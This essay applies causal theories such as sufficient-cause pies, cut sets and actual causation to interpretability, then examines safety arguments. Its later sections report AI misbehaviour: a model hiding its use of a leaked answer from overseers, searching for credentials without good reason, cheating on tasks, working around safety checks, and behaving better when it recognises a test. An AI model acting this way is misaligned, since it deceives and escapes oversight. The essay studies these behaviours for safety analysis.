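The model sometimes supports conclusions that a causal diagram alone does not. VanderWeele and Robins discuss a simplified study of 300 pairs of obese siblings, designed to test whether manic-depressive disorder and binge eating have a common familial cause. Among pairs in which the first sibling had manic-depressive disorder, binge eating in that sibling was positively associated with manic-depressive disorder in the other. The diagram allows such an association without a common cause. But if the relevant genes and environments never prevent either disorder, and never act together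 in the same pie, a positive association implies a common familial cause.

### How much control over a network helps

Researchers who study networks have far better data, because they can run the same prompt with two heads in all four combinations of intact and ablated. VanderWeele and Richardson assume that each person's outcome is fixed for every combination of exposures, which is a strong assumption about patients but is true of networks. As *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, a given input and intervention determine the activations and the output, so the only randomness comes from sampling the inputs or interventions.

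In a neural network, a researcher can test for a sufficient-cause interaction between components a and b with three runs. The researcher looks for a state of the other components in which the behaviour occurs when a and b are both intact, but not when only one of them is. The pie that is complete in the first run must contain both a and b, since otherwise it would still be complete in one of the other runs. With C and D ablated in the six-component network, the three runs show that A and B belong to the same pie. The test doesn't require monotonicity, but finding a suitable state may take a long search.

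Some ambiguity remains even with all four runs. For any one prompt, each of Lee's nine kinds of pie is either available or not, which allows 2⁹ = 512 backgrounds. Without pies that contain an absence, there are four kinds and 16 backgrounds. Sorting them by the result of the four runs gives, for example:

| The behaviour occurs | Backgrounds that fit, out of 512 | Backgrounds that fit without absences, out of 16 |
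|---|---|---|
| only with both heads intact | 1 | 1 |
| with either head or both | 17 | 2 |
| whenever the first head is intact, and only then | 5 | 2 |
| in all four states | 417 | 8 |

The first row is fully informative, because only a pie containing both heads can explain it. The 17 backgrounds in the second row include cases of both overdetermination and preemption. Ruling out pies that include the absence of a head leaves two backgrounds, which differ only in whether they have an extra pie containing both heads. That pie is not minimal, so a list of minimal sets omits it.

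In networks, as in epidemiology, working out the sufficient causes from the outcomes therefore depends largely on monotonicity. Researchers can check monotonicity in a network for a given prompt by running the combinations, whereas epidemiologists usually have to assume it. If it fails, several lists of sufficient causes may fit even when every outcome is known, as in VanderWeele and Richardson's example with three causes. Recording activations can then help researchers choose between the lists, as it does with overdetermination and preemption.

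Two practical limits remain. The number of states doubles with each extra component, and results for one prompt don't automatically apply to another. Researchers who want to generalise to new prompts have to test a sample of prompts, so they again face the ordinary problems of statistics.

### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

Other theories of causation try to identify what caused a particular event when several candidates were present. For heads P and K from the earlier discussion of preemption, both supply the answer under overdetermination, while under preemption P supplies it and K would do so only if P were missing.

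The simplest theory is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Neither head passes this test in either case, because the other head would still supply the answer.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed testing for dependence while holding other variables fixed. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's 2015 version, which allows the other variables to be fixed only at their actual values. A set of variables is a cause if changing it would prevent the outcome under these conditions and changing a smaller set would not.

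Under preemption, K was inactive in the actual run. Removing P while keeping K inactive eliminates the answer, so P is the cause. Under overdetermination, K was active, and removing P while keeping K active leaves the answer unchanged. Only changing both heads prevents the answer, so P and K together are the cause. Researchers perform much the same test when they ablate one head and freeze the others at their outputs from the intact run.

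Earlier versions of the definition also allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have. This makes it possible to score each component's degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the component. If heads K and P can each supply the answer, P makes a difference only after K is ablated, so k is 1 and P's responsibility is ½. In a monotone network, 1 + k is the size of the smallest cut set that contains the component. Responsibility therefore ranks the parts of the six-component network in the same order as the cut sets did, with A, D and E ahead of B and C.

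*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form to find small groups of pixels that are enough for a classification when the rest of the image is masked. Its tool, ReX, divides an image into four parts, tests combinations of them, and then subdivides the parts that matter. Finding exact minimal groups is computationally intractable, so ReX approximates them, and its groups cover only 3% to 5% of an image on average. A photograph of a bus had at least two such explanations: the rear tyre alone, and the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one.

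Chockler and colleagues also define a "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient group that contains a pixel. The same two scores can be worked out for network components:

| Component | 1/(1 + k) | Sufficient responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a two-part OR | ½ | 1 |
| Member of a two-part AND | 1 | ½ |
| A, D or E in the six-component network | ½ | ½ |
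| B or C in the six-component network | ⅓ | ½ |
| F in the six-component network | 0 | 0 |

ReX uses the first formula to approximate the second, although the two rank the OR and the AND in opposite orders. Reporting both scores would be more informative for networks. The first measures how much else must be removed before losing the component matters, and the second measures how little else must remain for the component to be useful.

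Chockler and colleagues can treat the pixels of an image as causally independent because masking one pixel doesn't change any other. That assumption doesn't hold inside a network, where ablating head P can change what head K does. A score based only on which heads are intact leaves out this dependence, so it gives P and K ½ each under both overdetermination and preemption.

Another definition of causation, known as NESS, is almost the same as Rothman's model. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes work by Sander Beckers, who defines a cause as a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. Beckers has since extended this account to models with chance outcomes.

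Applied to the two heads, these accounts give the following answers:

| Account | Overdetermination: P and K both active | Preemption: K active only without P |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither head alone | neither head alone |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | P and K together | P |
| Responsibility from ablations alone | ½ each | ½ each |
| NESS, applied to active heads | P and K separately | P |
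| Minimal sufficient sets | {P} and {K} | {P} and {K} |

Halpern's definition and NESS both distinguish the two cases because they depend on what each head did in the actual run, while minimal sufficient sets depend only on what the heads could do. Halpern's definition or NESS is therefore better for explaining why the model gave its answer in a particular run. Minimal sufficient sets are better for predicting the effect of removing a head, since in both cases the answer stays the same when either head alone is removed.

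### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a researcher first proposes a simple algorithm, then tests whether the network behaves as if it were running that algorithm. The researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm to a group of neurons and performs corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network. If the results agree for every intervention, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

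Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The output is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and then compares the two results. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, four neurons in the first hidden layer correspond to the first check and four to the second.

To test this, a researcher can run the network on triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is false. The researcher then runs the network on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair doesn't match, and copies the values of the four neurons for the first check into the original run. Neither pair should now count as a match, so under the algorithm the output should change to true, and it does. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and patching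 is a special case of it. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Causal abstraction handles the problem of units well. It lets researchers merge several neurons into one variable, or rotate the activations so that a direction spread over many neurons becomes a single coordinate. For example, if P and K both carry the right name, merging them gives one variable, "the name", and the redundancy disappears from the algorithm.

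But merging also hides whether the heads overdetermine the behaviour or one preempts the other. To find out, the researcher has to give each head its own variable and intervene on them separately, for example by changing P while holding K at its value from the original run. The theory allows this, but it doesn't require researchers to look for a second head they haven't thought of.

A high accuracy score doesn't show that the algorithm includes every sufficient set either. Suppose a researcher describes the six-component network as "(A and B) or (D and E)", leaving out {A,C}. Across all combinations of intact and ablated components, this description is right in 58 of the 64 cases, or 91%. It is wrong in the other six, where {A,C} is the only sufficient set left intact.

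A list of sufficient sets is a simple algorithm of this kind, in which each variable indicates whether a component is intact, so the two approaches are compatible. Causal abstraction is a general way to test a proposed description, and the sufficient-cause model is one form that description can take.

### Mueller's case for counterfactuals

Mueller concludes that researchers can keep counterfactual theories as long as they test combinations of components. Among the alternatives, regularity theories treat a consistent pattern as causation, which makes it hard to rule out mere correlation. Mueller has a similar concern about accounts that follow Mackie's 1965 paper and infer effects from rules. Another theory identifies causation with the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as energy, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer.

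Many of these theories also became attractive because counterfactuals are hard to observe in settings such as clinical trials. This isn't a problem in networks, where the remaining problem is the practical one of testing enough combinations. Mueller suggests greedy searches over groups of components, more varied prompts, and interventions that switch inactive components on as well as active ones off. Mueller also recommends developing methods on toy networks with overdetermination and preemption built in.

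Mueller argues that missing even a few redundant components matters, because networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Single ablations would then systematically miss particular kinds of mechanism, and the components researchers find would not be a representative sample.

The concern about correlation is reasonable for purely logical versions of Mackie's idea. VanderWeele and Robins give the example of a whistle that makes a distinctive sound when, and only when, someone blows it. The sound is sufficient to conclude that someone blew the whistle, but it didn't cause the blowing. A later layer of a network can likewise contain a reliable sign of what an earlier layer computed. VanderWeele and Richardson's definition avoids the problem because it requires that intervening on the set brings about the outcome. This makes the sufficient-cause model a counterfactual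 theory about combinations, which is what Mueller asks for.

Sufficient-component causation adds a way to choose which combinations to test and to draw conclusions from them. The six-component network has 64 combinations. If the network is monotone, seven runs, one for each of the three minimal sufficient sets and one for each of the four cut sets, are enough to establish the results of all 64. Finding the right seven takes more than seven runs, but a researcher who has them can stop. A researcher who is only advised to test combinations isn't told when to stop.

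The sufficient-component model doesn't help with the other problem Mueller raises, that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early feature in a network can strongly affect a later one that matters for the output, yet have little effect on the output itself.

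A list of sufficient sets has no arrows, so it can't represent such chains. Mueller shows why they matter with Pythia-70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. An earlier study had found a feature in the model that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit it reported did not show where that feature came from. Mueller repeated the search with that feature as the target and found a chain from features for individual numbers, through features for sequences of numbers in any order, to features for increasing sequences. To represent such chains, researchers would have to draw the sufficient sets on a causal graph of the network, as VanderWeele and Robins do for diseases.

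## What follows for safety arguments that rest on finding the cause of a behaviour?

After a language model does something harmful, its developer may want to explain that one output, prevent the behaviour, detect it when it recurs, or certify that it can't occur. The developer can claim to have found the cause in support of an argument for any of these. But a behaviour with several sufficient sets has several causes, and how many of them the developer has to know depends on the aim.

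### Four aims and what each requires

Suppose the six-component network produces something unwanted, such as instructions for a crime. Suppose also that its components are features that are active on only some prompts, and that the behaviour occurs whenever both features in {A,B}, {A,C} or {D,E} are active.

To explain one past output, the developer needs to know which set was complete on that prompt. If only D and E were active, they explain the output, even if A is involved in most other cases. A recording of that run is more useful here than an average over many prompts.

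To prevent the behaviour, the developer needs to remove a cut set, such as {A,D}. Checking a candidate set on one prompt takes a single run. If ablating the set stops the behaviour, the set blocks every route available on that prompt, including routes nobody has identified. But another prompt may open a different route. If the test prompts activate only A, B and C, a developer could remove A and find that the behaviour disappears in every test, even though D and E are still in place.

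To detect the behaviour, the developer needs a signal shared by every sufficient set, or one detector for each set. No component here belongs to all three sets. If each component is independently active on half of all prompts, the behaviour occurs on an average of 34 prompts in every 64, and some possible alarms perform as follows:

| The alarm sounds when | Occurrences caught, of 34 | False alarms |
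|---|---|---|
| A is active | 26 | 6 |
| A or D is active | 34 | 14 |
| {A,B} or {D,E} is complete | 28 | 0 |
| any of the three sets is complete | 34 | 0 |

An alarm that fires when A or D is active catches every case of the behaviour, because every sufficient set contains at least one of them. The same cut set can therefore be used for both prevention and detection. But A and D are often active without the other parts required to produce the behaviour, which causes the 14 false alarms. A better signal may exist later in the network, if all the routes pass through one point before they affect the output.

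To certify that the behaviour can't occur, the developer needs to identify every set of conditions sufficient to produce it, including sets that no test prompt has completed, and explain why each will always be missing at least one condition. The prompt supplies some of the conditions, so a set that requires an unusual request can stay incomplete through years of ordinary tests.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

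Tests can't certify absence, but they can limit how common a behaviour is. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts independently and the behaviour never occurs. If its true rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.001, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

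The bound covers all the sufficient sets together, whether or not anyone has identified them, which is an advantage over internal analysis. But the bound is loose for a widely used model, since at ten million requests a day it allows up to 10,000 occurrences a day. A set that is complete on 1 in 10,000 prompts would go undetected in all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

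The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and the grader recognises every occurrence. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 30 requests, and rewording makes no difference, the developer has in effect run 30 tests and the bound is about 1 in 10. If the tests are independent but the grader misses half the occurrences, the bound doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

Even a perfect set of tests supports a bound only for the distribution the prompts came from. The system card that accompanied Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how far tests and real use can differ. Anthropic looked in the model's text and activations for signs that it took a conversation to be a test. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, with another 9.4% ambiguous. In 465 transcripts from the company's own use of the model for coding, it found them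 in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

None of those 2,700 turns mentioned a test openly. If the turns were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such remarks would be about 1 in 900. But turns in one conversation are rarely independent, and counting each transcript as a single observation gives a bound of about 1 in 155.

Later in 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, although with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This matters for certification because a sufficient cause can include the absence of something. If a harmful behaviour occurs only when nothing suggests a test, running more recognisable tests will not reveal it.

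### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Safety arguments often rely on experiments that support a weaker claim than the argument needs. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

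On the lowest rung, a researcher predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. Accurate predictions show that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer produces it. On the middle rung, the researcher changes the activations and the model refuses more often. This shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that it acts on *the* refusal mechanism or will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On the top rung, the researcher takes one successful jailbreak prompt and asks what change would have made the model refuse, which gives an answer for that run only.

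The rungs correspond loosely to three of the four aims. Prediction can be enough to detect a behaviour, preventing it requires a successful intervention, and a counterfactual about one run helps explain one output. No rung is enough to certify that a behaviour is absent, because even a counterfactual answer doesn't show what the model would do on other prompts.

In their case study "Sufficient ≠ Necessary", Joshi and colleagues expand on their criticism of researchers who patch a set of components and then call it *the* mechanism. They cite the backup heads in GPT-2 small and the Hydra effect as evidence that other pathways may be equally sufficient. To show that the set is necessary, they would ask whether ablating it would have changed the output on the specific input. A researcher who wanted to show that the set is the only mechanism would also have to rule out the alternatives.

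They treat necessity as a counterfactual question that ordinary interventions can't settle, because the answer depends on what is held fixed. This seems too pessimistic for a network. A researcher can ablate the set and rerun the same prompt twice, once letting the other components react and once freezing them, and report both results. Uniqueness is harder to establish, but prevention doesn't require it, since a cut set works however many sufficient sets it breaks.

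Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of each claim's wording with that of the method behind it. For 53.5% of the claims (95% interval about 44% to 63%), readers could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. A typical case was describing a patching result as "the circuit". Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied work had the lowest, 35%.

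The figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the first annotation under human oversight, and when seven language models repeated the work, they agreed only moderately about how strong the claims were. The researchers also scored hedged claims as if they were unhedged. When they excluded gaps that might be mere convention, such as "the circuit" used as a name, the rate fell to 47%. They say explicitly that the figure does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable. The risk is in how others use such phrases, because a reader who learns that a developer has disabled "the deception circuit" will probably assume that the model can no longer deceive.

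### Necessity by a single removal

The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which treats ablation as the test of necessity, measures how necessary a component or group is with a score:

necessity score = 1 − (average performance after removal ÷ average performance before)

For a single component in a monotone network on one prompt, this agrees with the definition of a necessary component as one that belongs to every minimal sufficient set. The agreement doesn't extend to groups. In the six-component network with everything active, removing A and D together gives a score of 1 because {A,D} is a cut set, even though neither component belongs to every sufficient set. Removing A alone gives 0, the same as removing the irrelevant F.

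A high score is good evidence that removing the group prevents the behaviour on the prompts tested, but a component with a low score may still be involved.

The review's measure of behavioural coverage has a similar weakness. It is the share of prompts on which intervening on the identified components has a large enough effect. In the earlier example, a head belonged to a sufficient set on 50 of the 80 prompts with the behaviour, but had a spare on 40 of those 50. If only losing the behaviour counts as a large enough effect, the head's coverage is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, although it took part in 62.5% of cases.

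The review acknowledges that redundant pathways make strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve. It lists false confidence among the risks of interpretability, and gives the example of a report that concludes a circuit for deceptive behaviour has been completely removed when a backup pathway has emerged. A removal test would reveal the backup if the backup acted on the test prompts, because the model would still behave deceptively. Researchers can miss the backup if they check only that the circuit is gone, or if their prompts never activate the backup.

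In another of the review's examples, researchers find no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations, but the circuit is in the other 70%. Examining more of the model would help, but the share of components examined doesn't measure the share of sufficient sets found. For example, A, D and F make up half of the six-component network but contain no complete sufficient set.

The review recommends more precise wording. For example, researchers could report that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with attribution scores in the top 10%, which is much better than saying that no such circuit exists. But many attribution methods give low scores to components that have backups, so a search of the top 10% is biased against finding redundant circuits. Researchers could reduce this bias by removing the top-ranked components and ranking the rest again,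 as Gong and colleagues did for the backup heads.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Few developers have traced an unwanted behaviour to internal features as thoroughly as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, one model suggested robbing a bank.

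The OpenAI team looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen after fine-tuning, and tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Adding any one of these made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting any one reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

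In Rothman's terms, adding any one of the features, with the rest of the model as background, is an alternative sufficient cause of misaligned answers. The steering result doesn't show that each feature was sufficient at the strength it reached after fine-tuning, because the researchers chose much of the steering strength, raising it until 10% of answers were incoherent.

The subtraction results don't rule out redundancy among the ten features. Removing one of ten perfect substitutes would change nothing, but subtracting a direction can do more than remove a feature. It can push the activations past zero and so oppose the other nine features as well. This is more likely because the ten directions are more similar to one another than random ones are. Setting each feature to zero, alone and in groups, would better test whether they can replace one another.

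"Misalignment" also covers several behaviours. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Different training data activated different combinations of the ten features, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. Disabling a cut set of features for illegal advice may therefore not reduce false statements.

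The results are stronger for detection. The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It was visible when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

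At 5% bad data, the signal appears without the behaviour, like one slice of an incomplete pie. The signal is an early warning if the missing conditions arrive later, as they did here when the researchers added more bad data, and a false alarm if they don't. The signal also applies to a model as a whole, and the researchers didn't test whether the feature flags each harmful answer.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea of a shared signal. It cites earlier findings that independently fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction. It identifies the persona representation before any fine-tuning, then tests whether that representation is sufficient for the behaviour, using matched random controls. This is better evidence of a common cause than a feature identified after fine-tuning, though models that become harmful through other kinds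 of training may not share that cause.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also tried to undo the misalignment by retraining the model that had learned insecure code. After 35 short training steps on secure code, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, the score was 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some behaviours did not fully return to their original level within 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. They suggest that training in another field mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment and leaves more of the original habit in place.

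They conclude that this type of misalignment is easy to reverse and that features could serve as an early-warning system. They do not conclude that light retraining would fix every harmful behaviour. They also say their case was easy because they already knew what the behaviour was, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the features still meant much the same afterwards.

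### A risky-code feature in Claude

That last condition did not hold for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic collected transcripts that ended in misaligned actions, cut them just before the action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often than the pretrained model, but deceived and acted destructively modestly less often. Anthropic could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because the effect of steering a feature often changed during training. A group of features that blocks a behaviour in one version of a model may therefore not block it in the next.

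In some cases Anthropic had more success searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour, and found examples that rewarded very similar actions. Changing that data might prevent the behaviour even if no one knows which features produce it.

Anthropic found that a feature for "unsafe and risky code" affected one harmful action. In the transcript, the model was searching for login credentials in a part of the file system that it had no good reason to explore. Subtracting the feature made the search less common, because the model carried on with its task by ordinary means instead. Moderately increasing the feature also made the search less common, because the model refused to continue more often. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misaligned action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

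Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and its badness, so that at low strength it makes the action more likely to come up and at high strength it triggers a refusal. The behaviour would then have a pie with two slices, the idea of the action, which weakening the feature can remove, and the absence of a refusal, which strengthening it can remove. Either change may be enough to prevent the behaviour, but subtracting the feature also helps explain it, because stopping the search this way shows that the original run depended on the feature. An alarm based on the feature could be misleading, because its highest readings might come from runs in which the model refuses.

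Anthropic also uses features to screen transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card, an automated system sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking reached their 99th percentile. This can find many problems with little effort, but it doesn't measure how many harmful transcripts went unflagged. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would give an estimate.

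Features can help reconstruct what happened in a single past output. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, then came across the answer to its task in the results of an overly broad search. It submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that the search was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

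The second finding is more convincing because the model also wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The first is an inference that the cause was innocent, based on the absence of known signs of a deliberate search. This inference requires some confidence that every route to such a search would have activated a feature on the list.

### Taking away the signs of a test

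Models may behave better in tests than in real use because they recognise the tests. Anthropic investigated this in an earlier version of Mythos Preview by inhibiting the relevant representations. It derived one vector from each of three sets of prompt pairs, which differed in whether an agent recognised a test, whether anyone was monitoring its outputs, or whether it behaved differently when observed. Inhibiting these representations modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

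The increase shows that good behaviour on some prompts depended on what Anthropic inhibited. The limited effects are harder to interpret, as with any other null ablation. Recognising a test may not affect whether the model deceives, or something else may be sufficient to prevent deception. The model may also have still recognised the test through a representation that the three vectors missed. If so, it might behave worse in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

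The last possibility is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that, in a similar experiment on that model, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on awareness it did not express.

Cooperation with misuse also rose modestly in that experiment, and Anthropic gave two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to record the representation during real attempts at misuse. If it is usually active, the second interpretation becomes more likely.

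The essay *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports a clearer change in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to 8% after researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. The essay treats 8% as the more realistic figure, which is right only if the subtraction removed all of that awareness and changed nothing else. Either way, researchers could not use the 0% result to certify that the model would behave well without that awareness.

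### What a partial cause can support

People can prevent a great deal of harm without knowing all of its causes, as in Rothman and Greenland's smoking example. If each component of the six-component network is active half the time, disabling A lowers the rate of the behaviour from 53% to 25%. The developer can measure this benefit without knowing that D or E exists.

Whether halving the rate of a behaviour is good enough depends on the harm it does. It is worthwhile for flattery or bad advice, but for a behaviour that could cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs, the remaining 25% matters more than the reduction.

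Some interpretability researchers defend a pragmatic approach that puts useful interventions ahead of complete explanations. Joshi and colleagues describe this approach as choosing measurable tasks on which success would advance a larger goal, and judging methods by the results. They reply that success on such a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations consistent with success on the task but failure at the real goal. For instance, an intervention may break only the sufficient sets that the test prompts complete.

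The pragmatic approach seems right for prevention when a developer can keep measuring the behaviour after release, because the harm from any missed set will show up in those measurements. The reply is stronger for certification, where the developer has to rule out sets that have never been complete.

An argument can also combine internal and behavioural evidence. Suppose tests show that a harmful behaviour occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 requests, and an internal monitor catches 90% of occurrences. Undetected harm would then occur in at most 1 in 10,000 requests, but only if the monitor also catches 90% of the cases that the tests missed. If the developer used the same prompts to run the tests and to build the monitor, both may miss the same sufficient sets.

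The OpenAI team took a step towards avoiding this. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts from their misalignment test, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they needed a test for misalignment to confirm that the features caused it.

Developers' published assessments already mix the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card describes internal methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, draws on automated audits, monitoring of internal use, external testing and analysis of the model's internals. Monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It "did not find any instances" of long-term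 strategic deception, but the card does not claim that there were none.

The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It changed its assessment because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not a discovery about the model's internal parts.
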